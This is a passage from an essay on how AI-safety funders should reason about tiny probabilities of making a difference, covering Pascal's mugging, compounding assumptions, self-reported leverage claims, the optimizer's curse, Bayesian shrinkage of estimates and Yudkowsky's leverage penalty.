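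If returns did not diminish, a thousand grants like the foundation's would have a 0.75% chance of making a difference in the early scenario, the same as the government's. A thousand grants for the vast future would still have at most a one in a trillion chance, because they all depend on the same unlikely physics. For the obscure design, the chance can't exceed 1 in 10,000, however many donors contribute. Yudkowsky draws the line in much the same place. In his view, a large project that either succeeds or fails isn't a Pascal's wager just because each extra dollar has a tiny chance of changing the result. It becomes one when the whole route to a good outcome has a tiny probability and somebody uses the size of the payoff to shut down the discussion.

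The number of contributions the world could afford also matters. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum imagined spending $70 billion over 20 years, enough for ten million grants of $7,000. If each grant had a 1-in-10-million chance of averting extinction, the whole programme would have a good chance of succeeding. If each had a 1-in-a-trillion chance, the programme's chance would be about 1 in 100,000.

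Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, defends longtermism, the view that the far future matters most morally, against objections including the No Difference Argument. On this argument, each person's chance of affecting whether humanity goes extinct is so low that the person should ignore it. According to a *Summary* of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kosonen replies that people should consider their collective chance, as they plausibly should with asteroid defence, and that this chance is not negligible. The *Summary* conservatively estimates it at 1 in 100,000 or more for $1 billion spent on AI safety.

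A reader of this defence asked why someone who cares only about outcomes should use the collective's probability when they control only their own choices. The objection seems right about the expected value of one donation. Other people's gifts do not make yours achieve more, unless the project needs a minimum amount of money and theirs help reach it. If nobody else contributes to such a project, a gift of a thousandth of the money needed may achieve nothing. The collective probability is more useful for diagnosing whether a donor's chance of making a difference is small because the donation is small or because the idea is unlikely to work.

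### Small chances that people act on

To judge how small a probability must be to count as Pascalian, Gregory Lewis's *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* collects rough figures for risks that people already act on. Lewis regards 1 in 100 as clearly not Pascalian and 1 in 10 billion as reasonably Pascalian, and proposes a deliberately cautious threshold of one in a million. He thinks nobody should call a probability above that Pascalian.

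| What people guard against or try to do | Rough chance |
|---|---|
| An engine failing on a typical airline flight | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Serious injury from crossing a road once without looking | 8 in a million |
| A fatal crash caused by engine failure, per flight | at most 1 in a million |
| A building collapsing, per year | around 1 in a million or lower |
| Casting the deciding vote among 10 million voters | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million |
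| A planet-killing asteroid, per century | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million |

These are rough estimates. The engine figure comes from a rate of about one failure per 400,000 flight hours. For the road, Lewis starts from about 2,000 injuries a year among the UK's 70 million people, assumes each of them crosses once a day, and guesses that not looking multiplies the risk by 100. The voting figure uses a formula from early work on the subject, *k*/*n*, where *n* is the number of voters and *k* is between 1 and 10, depending on how close the election is. A tenfold error in any of these figures would not weaken his argument much.

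Most of the figures in the table are baseline risks, so Thornley's distinction applies to them too. Airlines use aircraft that can land on one engine, and pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators and plan for one before every take-off. A pilot who skipped a training session would probably still land safely after an engine failure, so the chance that the session prevents a crash on a given flight is well below one in a million. Lewis acknowledges this, and it supports his argument, because people still admire the diligent pilot.

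He is less careful when he says that Pascalian worries are unlikely to apply to attempts to reduce a baseline risk of 1 in 10 or 1 in 100. He allows for the work being a few orders of magnitude harder than its supporters think, but that allowance may be too small. A project aimed at a 10% risk falls below his threshold if it reduces that risk by less than one part in 100,000, and a single modest grant might well reduce it by less than that.

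Voting in a large election also falls below his line. With 100 million voters, the chance of casting the deciding vote is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100 million. People who defend voting as a form of charity reply that a better government benefits the whole population, so as the electorate grows, the benefit rises about as fast as the chance shrinks. A commenter on Lewis's post concluded that it would be odd to call voting sensible in a small election and Pascalian in a big one, and suggested that even a tiny probability is acceptable if solid evidence supports it. On this view, an asteroid-tracking programme with a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction would be acceptable if good astronomical data supported the figure.

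Lewis replied that he would rather adjust the estimate itself to account for weak evidence, cutting an outlandish one by several orders of magnitude if necessary, and then take the result at face value. This is the better habit for a planner, because a funder who cuts an estimate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million can compare the project with others, instead of still having to decide what to do with an estimate labeled "not robust".

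Most of Lewis's examples take little time, such as a second to look both ways or perhaps an hour to vote. A reader of Thornley's post fairly asked whether the chance that justifies wearing a seatbelt also justifies a career. A better comparison is with people who work full time to prevent unlikely disasters, such as structural engineers and the astronomers who track asteroids. However, an engineer works on many structures over a career, so the chance that the career prevents a collapse is far higher than the chance that one inspection does. A planner should therefore compare commitments of the same kind, such as two careers or two grants.

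The period over which a risk is measured makes a large difference. At 8 in a million per crossing, someone who never looks and crosses once a day for 70 years has about an 18% chance of serious injury. Lewis therefore loosens his threshold and counts a chance as large enough to matter if it reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing up the risk, although quoting a risk per minute can also make it look negligible. He concedes that people may spend too much on airline safety or asteroids, but says the mistake would then be that the costs exceed the expected benefits, and that an objection based on Pascal's mugging adds nothing.

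### Assumptions that pile up

Planners usually miscalculate a small chance by leaving something out. Suppose an institute wants to design inspections for a future AI treaty. Its work will matter only if AI develops slowly enough for talks, the major powers negotiate, they reach an agreement, the agreement includes inspections, and the negotiators adopt the institute's design. If each of these has a 40% chance given the earlier ones, the chance that the design will matter is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Someone who finds each condition fairly plausible may feel that the project as a whole is fairly plausible too.

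Each step's probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Powers that are already negotiating may be much more than 40% likely to agree. If the last two steps each have an 80% chance given the steps before them, the total is about 4%. A critic can make the estimate too low by splitting one step into four, giving each a low probability and ignoring the correlation between them. The institute may also be useful in other ways, such as training inspectors whom governments employ without a treaty, and these add to the chance that its work makes a difference.

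When Coral explains to Amber, the drone investor, why the project is doomed, Amber suggests planning as if everything Coral said were false, since she can only win if it is. Amber says she does this whenever her victory starts to look sufficiently unlikely. Coral can just about imagine a person doing it once in a lifetime, for a single unlikely assumption, but calls doing it more than once "sheer madness". The probabilities multiply, so three assumptions at 10% each leave Amber planning for a world with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being real.

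Yudkowsky returned to the subject in "Death with Dignity", an essay he published on 1 April 2022, half as an April Fools' joke. It supposes that humanity will almost certainly fail to survive advanced AI and suggests that people measure their work by how much it improves the log odds of survival. An imagined questioner wants to act as if a clever scheme will work, because everybody dies if it doesn't. Yudkowsky answers that people who reason this way make another such assumption with each new piece of bad news, usually without keeping count. He says that if there were a sound expected-value argument for betting everything on an improbable assumption, you could use it only once.

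He adds that survival, if it comes, will probably come through luck that nobody predicted, and that people who have kept planning for the real situation will be best placed to use it. A scheme built around one specific miracle helps only if that miracle happens, and it takes money and people from other work. These are good reasons to be suspicious of such schemes. His further rule, that a plan in an untested field which seems 40% likely to work actually has no chance, is much harsher. He gives no data for it, and a funder who believed it would turn down nearly every new research project.

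In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish accepts most of this but prefers a different framing. "Play to your outs", a phrase Delaney also used, comes from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is far behind will usually lose by playing safely and limiting the damage, so they should work out which cards could still win the game (the "outs") and play as if one of them will come up, however unlikely that is. Ladish says the strategy is identical to Yudkowsky's but the mindset is different, and he finds it more motivating than talk of dying.

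Ladish admits that his maxim could encourage people to assume whatever is convenient. He distinguishes such assumptions from those about something that has to go right in any plan that avoids extinction. A successful plan will probably need several such things, so a researcher may reasonably pick one and work on it even if the others are unlikely to come together in time. This is a good defence of dividing the labour, but it doesn't raise the chance that the work makes a difference. If a plan has five necessary parts and four of them have a 40% chance each, solving the fifth for certain matters only about 2.6% of the time.

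The maxim also depends on the player judging correctly how far behind they are. One reader of Ladish's post pointed out that if you are less far behind than you think, gambling on a particular card is usually worse than playing well. A funder who wrongly concludes that ordinary AI safety work is hopeless and moves the whole budget to a long shot would make the same mistake.

### Weighting and conditioning

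Playing to an out means conditioning on a scenario, or assuming it is true and planning inside it, whereas weighting keeps the scenario's probability in the calculation. Conditioning is useful for detailed work because nobody can design a project for every future at once, and inside a single scenario both methods choose the same plan. They differ when the planner has to compare that plan with options outside the scenario.

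Consider a campaign for AI regulation whose success depends on how much appetite for regulation there is, on a scale from 0 to 10. Low values are more likely, with the probability falling in a straight line to zero at 10. The chance of getting adequate rules follows a logistic curve, at 18% when the appetite is 4, 50% when it is 5 and 82% when it is 6. Near the bottom of the scale, any law will be too weak. Near the top, good laws will pass without the campaign. The campaign's leverage is proportional to the slope of the curve, so it peaks at 5. Multiplying the leverage by the probability gives these shares:

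| Appetite for regulation | Probability | Share of the campaign's possible impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 64% | 24% |
| 4 to 6 | 20% | 64% |
| 6 to 10 | 16% | 12% |

Nearly two thirds of the impact lies in a range with only a 20% probability. A campaigner who conditions on that range will prepare quite well for the futures that matter most, but will ignore the other 36% of the impact and easily forget that the range is improbable. Forgetting this does no harm if the campaigner has nothing else to do. But if the alternative is, say, a project that would help at any level of appetite, the campaign will look five times as good as it is. If the campaigner also conditions on a friendly government and a cooperative industry, each with a 20% probability, the campaign will look 125 times as good as it is.

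The card player can make the same error in the other direction by refusing to resign. Suppose winning is worth $100 to him and resigning now, which would give him a free evening, is worth $1. He should resign once his chance of winning drops below 1%. If he has trained himself to consider only the hands in which he wins, he will never notice when this happens.

Weighting also keeps attention on the scenarios planners have set aside. A group might devote all its effort to a scenario with a 5% probability because the work there looked tractable. If a discovery then makes work in a 10% scenario equally tractable, the group should switch, since the same effort would now be worth twice as much. But a group that has spent years assuming the 5% scenario may be slow to notice the discovery.

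### Writing the chance out

A planner can avoid most of these errors by writing the chance of making a difference as a chain of factors:

1. State the scenario and its probability. Estimate it as you would if you had no project to offer.
2. Put down the baseline risk within that scenario. The product so far is the most that any project could achieve there.
3. List everything else that must go right, giving each item a probability that assumes the earlier ones have happened. An assumption that you made for convenience goes on the list with its real probability.
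4. Estimate your own share, which is the chance that the result depends on your contribution when other people may do the same work.
5. Work out the chance that the project causes the catastrophe in the same way, and subtract it.
6. Repeat the calculation for the other scenarios in which the project might help or do harm, and add the results.

Here is how the estimate might go for the foundation's early scenario, if the grant would fund a team building a tool to detect when an AI system is deceiving its developers. The numbers are invented.

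| Factor | Estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over AI research within a few years | 25% | 25% |
| A catastrophe follows unless something prevents it | 20% | 5% |
| It involves a deception that the tool could detect | 30% | 1.5% |
| The team finishes the tool in time | 40% | 0.6% |
| The company that needs the tool uses it | 10% | 0.06% |
| The company acts on the warning, and that is enough | 50% | 0.03% |
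| The result depends on this grant | 2.5% | 0.00075% |

The last figure is the foundation's original 7.5 in a million. If there is also a 2.5-in-a-million chance that false reassurance from the tool leads a company into a catastrophe it would otherwise have avoided, the net chance is 5 in a million, or 1 in 200,000. This is smaller than the risk of crossing a road once without looking, but above Lewis's line.

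Multiplying every row except the last gives 3 in 10,000, the chance that the project as a whole averts a catastrophe. The adding-up reply supports using this number but nothing higher, because more donors would not make the company any more likely to use the tool. The foundation should spend its time on whichever row is both influential and poorly supported, here probably the 10% for adoption. If the true figure is 1%, the product of all the rows falls from 7.5 in a million to 0.75 in a million. The 10% also most likely came from the applicants.

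## Checking leverage claims made by those who benefit from them

A planner who writes out the chain of factors will get many of the numbers from people asking for money for the project, because they are usually the ones who know it best. A leverage estimate is self-reported when it comes from people whose work or funding it supports. Such an estimate can be too high even if nobody lies, and outsiders often have nothing better to use. The multipliers that planners apply to AI timelines are also largely self-reported, since most people who estimate them work in the field.

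### Where the multipliers come from

Levin is open about where his figure of 3 and 1/3 comes from. On Multiplier, he writes that he got it by "crudely repurposing" the median answers to a 2024 internal survey by Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, where he works. He doesn't give the wording of the question or the spread of the answers. The spread matters because the student choosing whether to take a master's degree should take it if the early multiplier is below 1.2. If a third of the respondents had answered 1, they would in effect have been advising the student to enrol.

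Levin's two arguments for a high early multiplier, that fewer people are working on the problem then and that their work is easier to target, come from Greenblatt, who adds two more. He argues that short timelines are riskier and that most kinds of work achieve more in riskier worlds. He says this depends on his views about the risk and about which work is best. He also thinks people plan better for a danger that feels close and concrete.

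Greater risk raises leverage on the logistic curve only until the risk reaches 50%, after which leverage falls. Someone who thinks early AI would almost certainly be fatal therefore can't use the argument from risk to support a higher early multiplier. Concrete scenarios are easier to plan for, but their vividness also makes them easier to overrate.

Greenblatt also gives an argument that doesn't depend on a multiplier. He expects work aimed at short timelines to remain fairly useful if timelines turn out to be long, more so than long-timeline work would be if they turn out to be short. The objection he takes most seriously is that much of the effort should go into improving the futures in which humanity keeps control, and that longer timelines offer more leverage for that.

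### What a saved future is worth

In their January 2026 Forethought note, Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor say they think arguments about short timelines usually leave out a factor. The benefit of lowering the risk of an AI takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future that humanity would otherwise have lost, and that value may depend on when AI arrives. The benefit of improving that future is the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover.

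To compare dates, the paper treats the value of the future as the chance of reaching a nearly ideal one. Each author estimated four probabilities for a world in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Every probability is conditional on no AI takeover and on the things in the rows above it having gone well.

| What has to go well | Taylor: 2027, 2035, 2045 | MacAskill: 2027, 2035, 2045 |
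|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls almost everything | 76, 80, 75% | 80.1, 86.5, 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97, 96, 95% | 98.5, 97, 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57, 65, 55% | 16, 19.5, 13.7% |
| Those values survive reflection and bargaining | 50, 55, 40% | 34.5, 41.6, 40.1% |
| Resulting value of the future | 0.21, 0.27, 0.14 | 0.044, 0.068, 0.043 |

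In her first row, Taylor estimates each country's chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody could challenge it. For 2027, she gives China a 10% chance and the United States 85%. She puts the chance of extreme concentration of power at about 50% if China wins and 22% if the United States does. Weighted by each country's chance of winning, the total is about 24%. For 2035, China's chance rises to 30% and the United States' falls to 55%, but the danger of a coup in the United States falls to 10% because progress is slower, so the total is about 20%. By 2045, China's chance reaches 50% and the total rises again.

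On Taylor's figures, the future is worth 29% more if AI research is automated by 2035 rather than 2027 (0.27 ÷ 0.21), and on MacAskill's it is worth 54% more. Someone working to prevent a takeover therefore has more leverage on the 2027 timeline only if they could reduce the risk by at least 29% or 54% more than on the 2035 one. If they could lower the risk by 1 percentage point in 2035, they would need to lower it by about 1.3 or 1.5 points in 2027. This comparison does not yet account for which date is more likely.

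If Levin's multiplier of 3 measures risk reduction alone, this correction lowers it to about 2.3 on Taylor's figures and 1.9 on MacAskill's. Both are well above 1.2, so the student should still skip the degree.

The 2035 future also has a higher total than the 2045 one, by 93% for Taylor and 58% for MacAskill. Taylor's four factors for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, rather than the 0.14 she gives as the total. Using 0.16 would cut her margin to about 75% and leave the order unchanged.

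Most of the advantage of 2035 over 2027 comes from the third and fourth rows. In Taylor's estimates, these rows make 2035 about 25% better, while the first two together add about 4%. In MacAskill's, the figures are 47% and 6%. The third and fourth rows also have the least evidence behind them. Taylor calls her numbers for them "illegible guesses", and her estimate of whether people with good enough values would have power differs more than threefold from MacAskill's.

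MacAskill and Taylor concede that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put the short timeline first. They initially expected later timelines to lead to better futures, but became unsure once they accounted for the growing chance that China would be ahead. They regard the missing factor, the value of the future, as their main contribution and the numbers as secondary, which seems right. A planner can take from them that this factor belongs in the calculation, but shouldn't treat 29% or 54% as measurements.

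Their advice also depends on who is asking. They find it plausible that researchers and policy specialists who already know the field could achieve 30–50% more risk reduction on short timelines, when skilled people would be scarce. But a funder would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. By 2035, there could be more organizations to fund, and a slower transition might give funders time to pay for large numbers of AI researchers under human control.

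Resources also grow. Forethought puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community, a network of donors and researchers that funds much AI safety work, at 10–25% a year. Eight more years at that rate would multiply its resources by between 2 and 6. That could fully offset Levin's factor of 3 if nobody else did more and the remaining risk stayed the same, but Forethought expects governments and other donors to spend more and less risk to remain.

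### Which reasons a funder can test

Delaney lists four reasons to act on shorter timelines and five to act on longer ones, without estimating the size of any of them. A funder can ask what evidence would count for or against each reason. Delaney did not make the suggestions in the right-hand column.

| Reason | Evidence a funder could look for |
|---|---|
| *Shorter:* few others will have time to help | A count of the people and money on the problem now, with a forecast for the early date |
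| *Shorter:* today's companies and methods will still lead | How well similar predictions from five years ago held up |
| *Shorter:* if overall risk is low, most of it comes early | The planner's own risk estimate for each date |
| *Shorter:* switching to longer plans later is easier than the reverse | Teams that have switched, and what it cost them |
| *Longer:* junior people will gain influence | The careers of people who joined the field years ago |
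| *Longer:* some work has stages that nobody can hurry | The history of comparable treaties and movements |
| *Longer:* a later US government may listen more | Very little before the elections |
| *Longer:* if overall risk is high, survival needs a late date | The planner's own risk estimate for each date |
| *Longer:* the best futures need more preparation | Hardly anything beyond guesses like Forethought's |

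About half of these reasons have a historical record to check, so an applicant who relies on one of them should be able to supply some of that record. The last reason has the weakest evidence, and Delaney notes that autocracies may lead AI development if it takes longer, which weighs against that reason.

Delaney adds that two people with the same beliefs about AI timelines should often focus on different timelines, with staff at leading AI companies and officials in important government posts concentrating on very short ones and high-school students on longer ones. An applicant who borrows Levin's figure of 3 therefore has to show that it applies to them.

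### Why the best-looking estimate is too high

A planner who picks the option with the highest estimated value will tend to be disappointed by it, even if every estimate is honest and careful. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

Suppose ten projects have exactly the baseline leverage, and the estimate for each is as likely to be too high as too low. If the typical error is a factor of 3, the highest of the ten estimates will usually be about 6 times the baseline. If the typical error is a factor of 30, it will be about 200 times the baseline. The estimators have no bias, but choosing the highest estimate mostly selects for the largest upward error. This overestimate grows with the number of options and the size of the errors, so it is worst where planners compare many speculative scenarios.

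Much of this selection happens before a funder sees anything. A research team drops the ideas that look weak, then describes its chosen technique in the scenario where that technique looks most useful. The foundation may receive only one application about the obscure design, but the team may have chosen that idea over a dozen others.

Leaving out the numbers doesn't solve the problem. In Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), a donor who compares groups by how good it feels to fund each one is still uncertain, may still be biased, and is still looking for the best option.

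A survey of specialists has a similar weakness. People who believe the early years matter most tend to choose work that has its effects early, so a match between someone's multiplier and their job doesn't show that the job led them to that multiplier. But people who thought the work had little leverage probably chose other work, and the survey won't include them.

Interests add a further bias. In *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, considers what would happen if donors simply gave to the charity with the highest estimate. Charities would have a strong incentive to announce that they were working on the most promising programme and to disclose nothing that might lower their estimate. He reports that the more GiveWell investigates a cost-effectiveness estimate, the more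 unjustified optimism it finds. The problem extends beyond charities assessing themselves. GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* reports major problems in one of the most prominent sources of such estimates for foreign aid.

### Counting the same credit twice

Several organizations can each make a true claim about the same success, and a funder who adds the claims together will count that success several times. The deception-detecting tool that the foundation might fund has a 3-in-10,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. Suppose the tool needs a research team, a training programme to supply the engineers, a donor, and a policy group to persuade the company to use it. Each can say that the project would fail without it and so claim the whole 3 in 10,000, which brings the total claimed to 12 in 10,000.

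Each claim is correct if the contributor's partners have already committed, because the whole result then depends on that contributor. If one funder is paying for all four, it should value the package once, at 3 in 10,000. The sum of the claims can also be too low. If two foundations are each willing to pay for the tool and either would step in for the other, neither makes any difference alone, but the project still needs one of them. A funder should ask what will happen if it says no, given what everyone else has already decided.

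Claims about attracting other people's money need the same treatment. Suppose an applicant says that each dollar from the foundation will bring in four more, and calls this fivefold leverage. If the other four dollars would otherwise have gone to work 80% as good as the applicant's, moving them adds the equivalent of 0.8 dollars. The foundation's dollar then achieves 1.8 times its direct effect instead of 5.

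Readers can also roughly check a whole field's claims by adding them up. In the foundation's early scenario, the baseline risk is 20%. If 500 groups each claim to lower it by a tenth of a percentage point, their claims total 50 points, more than the entire risk. Some groups must be claiming the same credit or overestimating their effect, but the total doesn't show which.

### Karnofsky's adjustment

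Karnofsky proposes combining each unreliable estimate with a prior, which is what you would have expected before seeing the estimate. In his example, a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars is probably better than one with three reviews averaging 5. The website BeerAdvocate handled the same problem by counting every beer as if it already had ten reviews at the site's average of 3.66. Under that rule, three perfect reviews give a score of about 3.97, and 200 reviews averaging 4.75 give about 4.70.

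Estimates of a charity's impact have no number of reviews to use as a weight, so the GiveWell post uses the size of the likely error instead. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics. If both the prior and the error follow a normal distribution, the adjusted estimate is the average of the prior mean and the new estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance:

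adjusted estimate = (*m* / *s*² + *x* / *e*²) / (1 / *s*² + 1 / *e*²)

Here *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the prior, *x* is the new estimate and *e* is the standard deviation of its error. When *m* is zero, the formula reduces to *x* × *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²). If *s* is then 1, an estimate of 10 shrinks to 5 when *e* is 1, and to about 0.1 when *e* is 10.

Karnofsky applies this to Pascal's mugging. Suppose the mugger claims a value of *X*, and the claim is so rough that its error is also *X*. The adjusted value is then *X* / (*X*² + 1), which falls as the claim grows, from about 0.1 when *X* is 10 to about 0.001 when *X* is 1,000. This result depends on the error growing as fast as the claim, which is a reasonable assumption for a stranger who can name any number he likes.

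He contrasts this with assuming a 99.99% chance that the mugger's figure is worthless and so multiplying it by 0.0001. That discount sounds cautious, but if *X* is a million it leaves a value of 100, while the formula leaves about a millionth. Dividing every bold claim by ten or a hundred also fails, because the right discount depends on how unreliable the claim is and how far it lies from the prior.

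### Adjusting the foundation's estimates

The foundation can adjust its leverage estimates in the same way. Leverage varies by multiples, so base-10 logarithms are easier to work with, where 0 is the baseline, 1 is ten times the baseline and 4 is 10,000 times. Suppose the foundation's experience suggests a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. About 95% of projects would then have between a tenth and ten times the baseline leverage.

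The applicants proposing the obscure design claim a leverage of 1 in 10, which is 10,000 times the baseline, or 4 on this scale. They have never tested the technique, so we assign their estimate an error of 1.5, or a factor of about 30 either way. The weight on their claim is 0.25 / (0.25 + 2.25) = 0.1. The adjusted figure is 0.4, or about 2.5 times the baseline.

For the early scenario, the claimed leverage is 3 times the baseline, or 0.48 in log10 units. The reasons for this claim are more ordinary, so an error of 0.5 seems fair. The claim then gets a weight of one half, which lowers the multiplier from 3 to about 1.7. The table uses the same error for the middle and late scenarios.

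| Scenario | Claimed multiple | Adjusted multiple | Chance of making a difference, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, early | 3 | 1.7 | 7.5 in a million | 4.3 in a million |
| B, middle | 1 | 1 | 5 in a million | 5 in a million |
| C, late | 1/3 | 0.58 | 0.83 in a million | 1.4 in a million |
| D, obscure design | 10,000 | 2.5 | 10 in a million | 0.0025 in a million |

The obscure design drops from first to last, and the middle scenario moves ahead of the early one. If the foundation divides its effort in proportion, the adjustment raises the middle scenario's share from 38% to 46% and the late one's from 6% to 13%, and lowers the early one's from 56% to 40%. The late scenario gains because the formula raises low estimates towards the average as well as lowering high ones.

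The formula corrects for random error, so a planner who suspects bias should subtract it first. If the obscure design's applicants are typically ten times too optimistic, their claim drops from 4 orders of magnitude to 3 and their adjusted multiple falls from 2.5 to 2, which hardly matters. A smaller bias matters more in a claim the planner trusts. If advocates of early timelines typically overstate their multiplier by a factor of 1.6, the early scenario's adjusted multiple falls from 1.7 to about 1.4.

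The adjustment does little to guard against an exaggerated stake. The applicants for the vast-future project claim a leverage of 1, which the formula, with an error of 1.5, cuts to about 3 times the baseline. This lowers the project's expected value from 1,000 to about 0.03, well below the middle scenario's 5. But the applicants could restore its lead by claiming a stake about 160 times as large, unless the foundation has some reason to doubt that figure too.

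### How sceptical the prior should be

The choice of prior is the weakest part of the method. In the comments on Karnofsky's GiveWell post, David Barry shows how much the result can depend on it. He starts with an estimate that one kind of charity saves a life for $100, and assumes that this is at the top 5% of the range. A typical charity of that kind then saves a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95% differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but for about $260 if they differ by a factor of 10.

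Toby Ord, commenting on the same post, agrees that people should adjust their estimates. If someone scores 150 on one IQ test, he says, you should expect a lower score on the next. But he thinks Karnofsky conflates the rule of maximizing expected value, which few people in the debate reject, with the use of unadjusted estimates to calculate expected value. He also argues that a normal or log-normal distribution is wrong for Pascal's mugging.

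The foundation can test how much its ranking depends on the prior by varying the prior's standard deviation. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 lifts the early scenario to 6 in a million, which puts it ahead of the middle one again, while the obscure design rises only to 0.017 in a million. Even with a standard deviation of 2, which allows for projects 10,000 times better than the baseline, the obscure design reaches only about 0.36 in a million. The order of the two leading scenarios is therefore a close call, but the obscure design clearly ranks below both.

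A stronger objection, from defenders of charities that work to prevent human extinction, is that these priors are far too confident. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the chance that any project really has 10,000 times the baseline leverage is less than one in a quadrillion. Experience with ordinary grants could not justify that much confidence. The defenders also warn that if an estimator has already allowed for scepticism, the formula would discount the same claim twice.

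The critics suggest treating a bold claim as either right or worthless. An early estimate by Anna Salamon was that research on AI risk saves about eight lives per dollar, and they compare this with roughly $1,000 per life for international aid. The research is then the better buy if the estimate has more than a 1-in-8,000 chance of being right. Salamon was working for the institute that later became MIRI, so the estimate was self-reported, but even a sceptical funder might hesitate to put its chance of being right that low.

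The obscure design does much worse on the same test. If the 10-point claim is true, the project has a 10-in-a-million chance of making a difference, so it beats the middle scenario's 5 in a million only if the claim is more likely true than false. A funder could doubt that about an untested technique without holding an extreme prior. Salamon's figure could be heavily discounted and still come out ahead because it was thousands of times better than the alternative, while the obscure design was ahead by a third at most. Before arguing about priors, a planner should work out how likely a claim has to be for its project to rank first.

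Karnofsky accepted part of this reply. He said that the possibility of an enormous benefit neither rules a charity out nor shows that it is a good one, and that he was objecting to a charity with no strong argument that it could make an impact.

In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky imagines someone who assigns such a small probability to having a huge impact that no evidence could change his mind. Even when the stranger in the street snaps his fingers and a giant silhouette appears in the sky, this person must go on believing that the offer is a fraud. If you doubt every sign of your own importance, however strong, you can't discover that you are in an important position. Some people have been in one, such as the scientists who first saw that a nuclear chain reaction was possible.

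Strong evidence can be easy to get. As the defenders of extinction-focused charities pointed out, the odds against the next stranger in a foreign city being an old friend may be billions to one, yet you recognize the friend in a moment. But people have tested their ability to recognize faces far more than their ability to judge claims about unbuilt AI systems. The foundation should expect to need better evidence than the applicants' confidence, but it should be able to say what evidence would be enough.

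Suppose it thinks that 1 in 1,000 claims like the one about the obscure design turns out to be true. An independent team builds a small working example of the design and tests the technique on it. The technique has a 90% chance of passing if the claim is true and a 1% chance if it is false. A pass would raise the probability of the claim to about 8%, but the project would still rank below the early, middle and late scenarios. If the technique also passed a test by a second team using different methods, the probability would rise to about 89%. The project's chance of making a difference would then be 8.9 in a million, and the project would rank first.

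The second test only works if it is independent. Karnofsky gives much more weight to a conclusion that several unrelated lines of analysis support, and the published case for AI timeline multipliers has fewer independent analyses than it seems to. Levin relies on Greenblatt for his arguments and shares, and Delaney cites MacAskill and Taylor. A funder who found the same multiplier in several of these sources could easily mistake one estimate for several.

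## Lowering the prior probability of having great leverage

The foundation took its prior from experience with ordinary grants when it shrank the applicants' leverage estimates. Robin Hanson answers Pascal's mugging with a prior based on counting people instead. Only a few people can ever decide the fate of a great many others, so anyone who seems to be in that position should start with a very low prior probability that they are. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty.

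### Counting the people who could be responsible

Suppose you hear that an eccentric millionaire will let one resident of your town of 50,000 decide how to spend her fortune, and you think the story has a 1-in-10 chance of being true. Your chance of being the resident who decides is 1/10 × 1/50,000, or 1 in 500,000. Someone who pays the mugger forgets to account for how unlikely they are to be the person chosen. Even if a stranger somewhere has magic powers and will save a million people when one passer-by hands over five dollars, you are far more likely to be one of the million than the passer-by.

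Yudkowsky's version of the argument allows for shared responsibility. He counts a person as solely responsible for an event if the chain of causes leading to it passes through no more than 10 people's decisions, so at most 10 people can be solely responsible for any one event. He defines a person's "fate" as an event so decisive that at most 10 such events can happen to anyone. Each person's fate can therefore depend on at most 10 × 10 = 100 people. A population of *N* has at most 100 × *N* links between a person and someone responsible for their fate. Anyone responsible for the fates of *X* people accounts for *X* of these links, so there can be at most 100 × *N* / *X* such people. A randomly chosen person has at most a 100/*X* chance of being one of them.

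The stranger now gains nothing by naming a bigger number. If he promises to save a million people, your prior chance of being in a position to save them is at most 1 in 10,000, so the offer is worth at most 100 expected lives. If he promises to save a googolplex, the chance falls in proportion and the offer is still worth at most 100.

### Why Yudkowsky wants a complexity penalty too

But 100 expected lives, or even one, would be a bargain at five dollars. Yudkowsky imagines a victim who gives the stranger's story a probability of 1/*X*, which makes the offer worth one expected life, and who then haggles until the stranger agrees to save *X*/500 people for a penny. With a leverage penalty alone, anybody with a tall story could sell you expected lives for very little money. The total number of expected lives across all such possibilities would also be infinite, because a 1/*X* chance of saving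 *X* people is worth one expected life however large *X* is.

A complexity penalty alone fails because a few extra bits are enough to name a vastly larger number, as the mugger showed. Even without a mugger, when a planner adds up expected value over every possible hypothesis, the less probable ones contribute more and more, so the sum never converges. Ordinary predictions don't have this problem because no hypothesis can give an event a probability above 1.

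Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the complexity penalty. The first cancels the size of the promise, and the second shrinks what remains. If the story takes 100 bits to specify, the stranger's offer is worth roughly 10^-30 expected lives, whether he promises a million lives or a googolplex. The complexity weights of all possible stories add up to no more than 1, so the total expected value across them stays finite.

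### The evidence that you live on Earth

When we apply the penalty to humanity, it at first seems to rule out our decisions mattering much. About 10^11 people have ever lived. The galaxies we could one day reach contain something like 10^80 atoms, and Yudkowsky supposes, very loosely, that they could support 10^80 centuries of life. If the people of Earth determine whether any of that life exists, 10^11 people are responsible for 10^80 life-centuries. He puts the prior probability of being in such a group at about 10^−68.

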